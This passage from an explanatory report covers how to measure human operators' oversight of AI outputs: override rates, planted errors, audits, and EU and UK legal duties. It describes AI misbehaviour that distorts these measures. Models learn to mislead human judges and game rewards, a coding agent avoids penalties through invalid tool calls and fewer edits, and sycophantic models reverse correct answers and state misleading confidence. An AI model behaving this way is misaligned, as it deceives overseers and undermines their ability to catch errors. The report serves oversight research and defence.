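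Suppose an operator reviews 100 outputs, half of them wrong, and approves 45 of the 50 right ones. If the operator accepts 41.0% of the wrong outputs, the override rate is about 34%. If training raises that acceptance to 65.1%, the override rate falls to about 22%, although the AI is wrong just as often. A manager who assumed that the operator's catch rate and false-rejection rate had stayed the same would calculate from the override rate that the AI's error rate had halved, from 50% to about 25%.

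The signal detection scores would make the operator look less skilled and more trusting, even if the operator were applying exactly the same standard as before. Sensitivity would fall from about 1.5 to 0.9, and the criterion would rise from about 0.5 to 0.8. Wrong outputs now arouse less suspicion, which lowers sensitivity and shifts the midpoint from which the criterion is measured, so the criterion rises. Scores from before and after an AI update are therefore not directly comparable.

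Later work disputes how far Wen and colleagues' result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

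Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model also mattered. They did not rerun the human study or retrain the other two models. In a longer version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

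In a reply printed in the same article, Wen's team says that truncation is common among companies with less computing power, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because real people with limited time can't check long sources either.

The critique gives good reason to doubt that RLHF usually has effects this large, but it doesn't overturn the finding that human judges accepted more wrong answers even though they had the passages. The flawed set-up also resembles what happens when an operator approves a change without opening the file. Like a reward model that wasn't given the passage, the operator can base their approval only on how the output looks. An AI trained on hasty approvals may therefore behave more like the model in the original experiment than the one in the corrected version.

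### Fewer outputs for people to reject

An AI can also raise its approval rate by producing fewer outputs that people might reject. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether developers accept its suggestions for their next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

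0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. After training with a more complicated reward of this kind, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, total acceptances rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

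Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300. The new one would make 790, of which developers would accept about 303, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. This may be a real improvement, since every unwanted suggestion is a distraction. But a model whose suggestions were no better could do almost as well by withholding 210 that developers would have rejected. That alone would raise the acceptance rate from 30% to 38%, a relative increase of 27%.

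The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the accepted suggestions were right, or whether the missing ones were useless or correct but unfamiliar. Under the simplified reward, a correct suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance loses 0.05 on average, while a wrong one with a 60% chance gains 0.35.

The same reward could be dangerous in an AI overseer. Suppose an overseer raises 100 warnings, all about real flaws. Developers accept 90% of the 60 warnings about obvious flaws and 20% of the 40 about subtle ones, so they fix 62 flaws and override 38% of the warnings. An overseer trained to have its warnings accepted would stop raising the subtle ones. The override rate would fall to 10%, but developers would fix 54 flaws instead of 62, and the 40 subtle flaws would become silent misses.

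*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two less obvious ways in which Cursor's coding agent, Composer, avoided judgement. One involved tool calls, which are requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded invalid calls from the training data, so Composer was never penalised for them and learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures, although its account does not explain how the company noticed the problem.

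Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed the editing rate falling sharply, and the company changed the reward to stabilise it. The number of refused edits could have fallen throughout this period while developers got less work done. Investigators can guard against this by measuring edits, refusals, questions and failed calls per task assigned, instead of refusals per edit shown.

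Cursor argues that real users are harder to cheat than artificial tests because they are trying to get something done. Its comparison of two versions of Composer gives this some support. The newly trained version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Edit survival is a better measure than approval because developers have time to change their minds, but edits with unnoticed bugs also survive.

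Frequent updates also make operator behaviour harder to measure. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a month of one developer's records could cover more than 100 versions. Unless the log records which version produced each output, a change in the AI will look like a change in the developer.

### Disagreements disappear

Schemmer and colleagues' reliance scores, like those in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. There are fewer of these cases if the AI sees the person's answer and adopts it. AI researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

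Many models also change their answers when a user challenges them. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine, then contradicted every answer. The models, all older than the current generation, reversed between 15.5% and 34% of their answers. On average, 19.4% of all answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

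Jittham reports that contradiction lowered average accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. Reversals on that scale should have lowered it by about 13, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The direction of the effect is still clear enough to matter for an approval log, because if a developer disputes a correct block and the overseer withdraws it, the log may show agreement where it would otherwise have shown an override.

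Mirroring can reduce accuracy without changing the reliance scores. The operator who judged 200 commands initially disagreed with the overseer on 40 of them. Suppose the overseer now sees the operator's answer before giving its own and copies it in a random half of those 40 cases, while the operator treats the remaining 20 disagreements as before.

| | Overseer judges independently | Overseer copies half the disputed answers |
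|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 40 | 20 |
| Final answers that match the overseer's | 95% | 97.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Operator's final accuracy | 89% | 84.5% |

The operator loses 12 corrections from the overseer and avoids only 3 harmful switches. Both reliance scores stay the same, though relative self-reliance now depends on 5 cases instead of 10. An investigator who looked only at agreement would think the arrangement had improved.

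An agreeable AI can harm novices' work without changing how much they rely on it overall. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novice students debugged two machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. They relied on both chatbots about equally often, but spent 47.4% of their working time over-relying on unhelpful advice with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. They achieved about 5% of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot and 49% with the corrective one.

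The students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability, and 71% did not notice that one was more sycophantic. Neither a count of how often they relied on the AI nor a trust questionnaire would have revealed the difference. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had designed one chatbot to agree with mistakes. The study therefore shows how sycophancy can affect the measures, but not how much sycophancy approval training produces.

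Users' ratings seem to discourage an AI from keeping its position when a user disagrees. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model different instructions to create four personas. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the persona that put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers right. The model with no special instructions scored 59.6%, and the persona instructed to agree scored 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the personas. They rated the accuracy-first persona lower than the model with no special instructions, with averages of 3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust.

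The researchers measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, so the raters were not choosing between right and wrong answers. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first persona's tone more than its disagreement. The most agreeable persona did not get significantly better ratings than the model's default behaviour.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence. Its 1,500 participants made decisions drawn from 30 economic tasks, some after a chat with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the chats moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. A more sycophantic version weakened the shift away from initial leanings, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed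 249 researchers, most of whom had expected the AI to reinforce people's leanings.

Together, the two studies suggest that approval training is more likely to keep an AI about as agreeable as it is now than to make it ever more agreeable. That is still a problem for measurement, because ordinary models already agree with users a great deal. Naveed and Fain's default model sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral.

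Training can also overshoot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

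Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The users' response was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether people liked the answers.

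### Stated confidence drifts from accuracy

Operators often use an AI's stated confidence to decide which outputs to check. UC Irvine (2025) describes a 40-question experiment in which changing an AI's wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure" strongly affected people's confidence in its answers. Stated confidence is useful to operators only if it tracks accuracy, and Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that it often does not. Google's Gemini, for example, played Pictionary very poorly but overrated its ability.

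Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how misleading confidence affects reliance. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Its confidence was appropriate on eight puzzles (high when it was right or low when it was wrong), misleading on seven (high when it was wrong or low when it was right) and medium on five.

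The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were appropriate and by 2 points when they were misleading. The researchers' bias figures imply that people gave up a right answer for wrong advice about one time in eight with appropriate labels and nearly one time in three with misleading ones. People who were wrong at first ignored right advice about a third of the time with appropriate labels and more than four-fifths of the time with misleading ones. So the same people would seem fairly well calibrated on the puzzles with appropriate labels, but both over-reliant and under-reliant on the puzzles with misleading ones.

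Some of the gap may come from the puzzles, since the appropriate and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order. The researchers also scripted the AI's confidence, so the study doesn't show that approval training makes confidence misleading, but the participants' ratings give a reason to expect it. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The difference between appropriate and misleading confidence was much smaller, at 2.21 and 2.09 respectively. Training on ratings like these would reward an AI far more for expressing high confidence than for expressing appropriate confidence.

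If approval training changes how often an overseer marks its verdicts as uncertain, an operator with sensible habits can look careless. Suppose an overseer gives 100 verdicts, 10 of them wrong. It marks 20 as uncertain, including 8 of the wrong ones, and the operator checks those 20 and accepts the rest. If the checks are perfect, the operator catches 80% of the errors. After approval training, the overseer still gets 10 verdicts wrong but marks only 5 as uncertain, including 2 of the wrong ones. An operator who follows the same rule now makes a quarter as many checks and catches 20% of the errors. The operator now trusts the overseer too much, and the log looks like that of someone who has stopped paying attention, but the cause is the change in the overseer's labels.

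### When people game the measures

People can also distort the measures when their employer sets targets based on them. Suppose a company worries about rubber-stamping and requires operators to override at least 5% of outputs. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, even an operator who catches every error would have to override about four correct outputs for every wrong one to meet the target. The easiest way to comply is to override every twentieth output without reading any, which produces a record like Operator B's.

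Operators who want to avoid trouble would probably choose token overrides with little consequence, such as refusing a harmless command and approving an identical one a minute later. Investigators can look for these reversals, and can check whether overrides cluster near the end of a reporting period or whether an operator rejects correct outputs as often as wrong ones. If the company also uses overrides to train its AI, token refusals would add misleading examples to the training data.

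A minimum review time is just as easy to satisfy. If the software disables the approve button for 60 seconds, an operator can answer email until it works again. A mixture model would then class these approvals as effortful instead of rapid. A cluster of approvals between 60 and 62 seconds, with no scrolling or opened files, would reveal them. At 200 outputs a day, the rule would also add at least 3 hours and 20 minutes of waiting, which would give operators a strong incentive to get around it.

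Managers have their own ways to improve the figures. They can plant easy errors to raise the catch rate, or encourage automatic approval rules, which keep risky commands out of the approval record. They can also set a target that discourages checking, such as Cigna's monthly scorecards of cases cleared. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the planted errors and check which actions the approval record leaves out.

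### Testing the defences

The simplest defence is to keep operators' overrides, ratings and drill results out of the AI's training data. This prevents training from directly optimising those records, but it may not be enough. Wen and colleagues did not train their models on the judgements of the people in their experiment. The programming model's reward depended only on two simple tests, yet people's approval of its programs rose by 14.3 points.

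The reward worked as a substitute for those people because it had the same weaknesses. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. An AI can therefore become better at winning an operator's approval without any data from that operator. An organisation needs to know what its supplier rewards, as well as whose data the supplier uses, to judge the risk.

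Independent ground truth gives stronger protection. In the example with 100 outputs, an audit would show that half were still wrong after training. An override rate of about 22% would then mean that the operator caught at most 45% of the errors, whereas the earlier rate of about 34% allowed for up to 69%. A manager with the audit results would see the fall in the override rate as a warning, though without them it might look like progress.

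Auditors need better evidence than operators have, or the same outputs will mislead them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, many of the wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student had written, and only the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, exposed them. Automated detectors may not help. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified programs that another model had deliberately sabotaged, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in their experiment.

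Ground truth also helps when developers include it in the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of imitations of human judgement, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The improvement that Chandna and colleagues got from full passages is consistent with this. But developers can do this only for work with checkable answers, and operators' judgement tends to matter most where answers are hard to check.

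Planting errors that the AI did not write helps distinguish a change in the operator from a change in the AI. If an operator keeps catching 80% of a stable set of hand-written errors but catches fewer of the AI's own, the AI's errors have probably become more convincing. If both rates fall, the operator is probably checking less carefully. Planted errors have to stay out of the training data, since an AI trained on operators' reactions to them would learn which errors operators miss.

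Hand-written errors are a poor guide to how many of the AI's own errors an operator catches, though. In Wen and colleagues' first setting, people caught 59% of the wrong answers from before training but only 35% of those from afterwards. A drill using the older errors would have overstated how many of the newer ones people caught. Investigators should therefore run a second set of recent, confirmed errors from the current version of the AI. They would need about 70 errors in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

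To preserve disagreements, the software can require an overseer to record its verdict before it sees the operator's. A team can also contradict a sample of the overseer's verdicts that the team knows are correct, and count how many the overseer reverses. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this tendency to give in. Naveed and Fain's four personas all scored between 53% and 54.3% on neutral questions, but their accuracy under pressure ranged from 8.7% to 81.9%. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release because of testers' doubts, even when users' ratings look good.

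## Running the measurements together and judging an operator

An override rate is hard to interpret without the AI's error rate, and a catch rate on planted errors is hard to interpret without knowing what the operator could have caught alone. An investigator therefore has to combine the measures, and the order of measurement matters because some measures change the behaviour that others record.

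### The order of work

1. Audit a random sample of the overseer's verdicts, including accepted ones, to estimate how often it is wrong.
2. Log overrides, decision times and opened files for a few weeks, with the version of the AI behind each verdict.
3. Plant errors among the operators' ordinary work, along with some verdicts known to be right.
4. Give the same items to comparable colleagues who have the same amount of time but can't see the verdicts.
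5. Compare the two groups' catch rates and false-rejection rates, and check the result against the override log.
6. Decide on the likeliest cause and change one thing.
7. Measure again with fresh items.

The audit comes first because it provides both an error rate and realistic errors to plant. Logging comes before planting because operators who have just failed a drill may check more carefully than usual.

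### A worked case

Suppose a team of 20 operators sees an AI overseer's "safe" verdicts on an agent's commands and can still refuse any command. Auditors check 400 of these verdicts, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each, and find 12 wrong. The error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Blocks would need separate figures.

The operators override 1% of the verdicts. Since every caught error is an override, they catch at most a third of the errors, or at most 58% if the true error rate is at the low end of the interval. The audit and the log together show that the operators accept many wrong verdicts, but not why.

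The investigators then plant 60 dangerous commands with "safe" verdicts, three for each operator. The operators refuse 15 of them, a catch rate of 25% (interval about 16% to 37%). A randomly chosen group of colleagues judges the same commands without verdicts and refuses 36, or 60%. The gap is 35 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 17 to 50, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

This result is evidence of over-reliance because their colleagues' results show that people like the operators can recognise most of these commands as dangerous in the time allowed. The operators missed 45 commands but would have missed 24 at their colleagues' rate, so the wrong verdicts probably account for about 21 of the misses.

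If the colleagues had also refused only 15, the same 25% catch rate would suggest that the operators were unable to catch more, and they would need training, better information or more time. But it would not rule out some over-reliance, because with 60 items in each group, a true gap of up to about 15 percentage points could still produce equal scores.

The colleagues might also have caught more dangerous commands by refusing more of everything, so both groups need to review some harmless commands too. Suppose the operators refuse 0.3% of the harmless commands and the colleagues refuse 5%. In 1,000 commands, 30 of them dangerous, the colleagues would stop about 10 more dangerous commands than the operators but refuse about 46 more harmless ones. The colleagues' approach would be better only if missing a dangerous command does more than about four times as much harm as refusing a harmless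 one, which is almost certainly true for commands that can wipe a database.

The override log can be used to check whether the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the operators catch 25% of real errors, and 3% of verdicts are wrong, caught errors make up 0.75% of all verdicts. The operators overrode 1% of verdicts, which leaves 0.25% for refusals of harmless commands, close to the 0.3% measured directly. If they had caught 60% of the planted errors, and caught real errors at the same rate, they would have overridden at least 1.8% of verdicts. An override rate of only 1% would then suggest that the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

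Over-reliance describes an operator's behaviour, and too much trust is only one possible cause. To check whether trust is the cause, investigators can ask each operator how many of 1,000 "safe" verdicts they expect to be wrong. An answer of 1 or 2, when the audit implies about 30, would be good evidence of too much trust. An operator who answers 30 but still accepts nearly everything may be short of time, or may expect blame for refusing a command that the overseer has cleared.

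### Other patterns and their causes

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce risk. Over-reliance is only one of several ways to fall short of these conditions. For example, someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may get so bored that their mind wanders, regardless of how much they trust the vehicles.

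| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators catch far fewer planted errors than unaided colleagues | Over-reliance | Ask how often they think the overseer is wrong, and see whether they opened the items they missed |
| Operators reject many correct verdicts and would have done better by accepting them | Under-reliance | Score passes and blocks separately, and read the reasons for the overrides |
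| Operators and unaided colleagues both catch few planted errors | Inability | Give another unaided group more time, and a third group better information |
| Catch rates fall late in a session or when the queue is long | Overload | Give a random half of the operators shorter queues |
| After an update, operators catch fewer of the AI's own errors but as many of a fixed planted set | A changed AI | Audit the new version and plant some of its recent errors |
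| Operators can describe the fault but accept the output anyway | Lack of authority, or fear of blame | Find out what happened after earlier refusals |

Inability and overload are easy to confuse when the unaided group works at the same hurried pace as the operators. If these colleagues catch 15 of 60 errors with ten seconds per item but 40 with two minutes, the pace is the problem. If they still catch only 15, they probably lack knowledge or information.

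Causes can also occur together. An update may make an AI's errors more convincing in the same month that a manager doubles the queue. Investigators who change the queue and the display at the same time won't learn which change helped.

### Judging one operator

The worked case provides very little evidence about any individual operator, because each saw only three planted errors. Even if each of the 20 operators caught 60% of errors in the long run, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of them missed all three.

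The spread of scores can still show whether operators differ. If everyone had a 25% chance of catching each error, there would be only about a 4% chance that two or more of the 20 operators caught all three. If the 15 catches came from five operators who each caught all three errors, nobody's individual catch rate would be close to the 25% average. Investigators should then find out what those five do differently before changing anything for the whole team.

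One way to avoid overreacting to a small sample is to pull each operator's score towards the team average, according to the reliability *r* of the test:

estimated catch rate = team average + *r* × (operator's score − team average)

Suppose the team average is 60% and one operator catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%. The airport data implied a reliability of about 0.27 for 20 images, which would put the best estimate of this operator's true catch rate at about 55%. With 214 images and a reliability of 0.8, the same score would give an estimate of 44%. A manager could reasonably offer extra training based on the first result, but should wait for a result about as reliable as the second before making a decision that affects the person's job.

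Operators also need comparable work if they are to be compared fairly. Someone who handles the riskiest commands will meet harder errors and have more reason to override, so investigators should assign planted items at random.

### Drift and the number of cases

Catch rates vary between rounds of testing even when nothing has changed. With 60 planted errors a quarter and a true catch rate of 60%, two successive results can differ by 17 points by chance. A gradual decline is easier to detect over several rounds. If a team catches 36, 32, 29 and then 25 of its 60 planted errors, no single drop is convincing evidence of a decline, but a trend that steep would arise by chance about one time in 26. Repeating the unaided comparison each round helps show whether the newer errors were harder to catch.

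The number of cases needed depends on the smallest gap investigators want to detect. If unaided colleagues catch 60% of errors, investigators need about 30 planted errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. They need about 170 for a fall to 45% and 380 for a fall to 50%. The audit may also need more verdicts. Estimating an error rate of 3% to within one percentage point either way takes about 1,100 verdicts instead of 400.

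### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, credit scoring and asylum decisions. An overseer that checks a coding agent would usually fall outside this class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from this class.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's rules on human oversight. The provider, which develops the system, must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

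The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for the deployer, which uses the system. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Six months of logs would cover only half of the year-long decline described above, so a deployer that wants to detect drift may need to keep them longer, where data protection law allows.

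Neither article applies yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that technical standards arrived late, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

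Even once Article 14 applies, a breach of the awareness rule will be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that awareness is a state of mind, that one decision can rarely prove bias, and that the right answer is often in dispute. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check decision time stamps for signs of inattention. They suggest that testing an oversight arrangement experimentally, much as in the worked case, could be the "gold standard", but the cost makes them doubt that legislators would require it for every high-risk system.

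Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this could encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. This would harm deployers and the people whose cases operators wrongly decide. An organisation that measured only over-reliance would likewise miss under-reliance.

EU data protection law adds a separate test for important decisions about people. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and a token human check does not exempt them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can fail this test even if the organisation has met its duties under the AI Act. They cite the EU Court of Justice's ruling on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, where the key issue was whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person could depart from it.

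Regulators treat frequent agreement with an AI as a reason to investigate. In its 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch regulator called the rejection rate a "starting point for further investigation", as quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). The draft also recommended tests with planted errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes an algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, when a human assessor can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Auditors who check such overrides need the same outside information, or they will count a good override as a false rejection.

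The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view of agreement. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires a suitably trained person with real power to change the outcome to consider the relevant facts in every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. If an AI overseer under delegated approval made significant decisions about people, any that no person reviewed would therefore count as solely automated and need extra legal safeguards.

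In a case study of recruitment software in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager looks properly at candidates with a "green" score but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. The manager's average review time could still look acceptable, so investigators need to measure review times separately for each kind of score.

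The ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide, tells organisations to log overrides with reasons, give reviewers manageable caseloads and set their own sample sizes and error tolerances. It also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), has published a checklist for EU institutions to assess their own oversight, but says it is not a formal compliance test.

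The two AI Act articles and the ICO's guidance set no behavioural threshold, such as a minimum override rate, catch rate or review time. This is probably sensible, because people can easily meet such targets without checking anything. Each organisation therefore has to decide how large a gap between operators and unaided colleagues it will tolerate, preferably before it sees the results.

### Remedies and their costs

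Few remedies have good evidence, and most of that evidence comes from studies of AI advisers or older automation. Laux and Ruschemeier name workload and training among the factors thought to affect automation bias, but did not measure the effect of changing either. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from displaying the AI's confidence.

Requiring people to record a judgement before they see the AI's reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but led people to accept more wrong advice in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues. If each first judgement takes 30 seconds, an operator with 200 verdicts a day will also spend 100 minutes a day recording them. A team could reduce this to about ten minutes by limiting the requirement to the riskiest tenth of cases.

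Sending operators fewer prompts may help them read the ones that remain. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals fell over long sessions, which suggests this but doesn't prove that shorter queues would raise the catch rate. With fewer prompts, the overseer decides more cases alone, so cutting them makes most sense where an audit has shown that its passes are dependable.

Letting operators see the AI fail during training has a clearer effect on how much they check. In the life-support simulation, people who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis checked later diagnoses more fully, but people who had seen it miss alarms did not. Trainers therefore need to show operators each important kind of error, but too many failures could teach them to distrust an overseer that is usually right.

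Showing people evidence without a verdict improved their accuracy on hard cases in Google DeepMind's first round of fact-checking, but not in a later round with more practised people. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance there. Planted errors with quick feedback helped students find rare targets in one laboratory study, but false alarms rose along with hits in a study of simulated tumours.

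Since the evidence is so mixed, a team should test a remedy on a random half of its operators before adopting it. In the worked case, ten operators might record their own judgement first while the other ten work as before, with 60 new planted errors for each group. If the first group catches 33 and the second 16, the remedy has probably worked, provided that the first group still refuses only about 0.3% of harmless commands. If it now refuses 6%, its operators may only have become more suspicious of everything.
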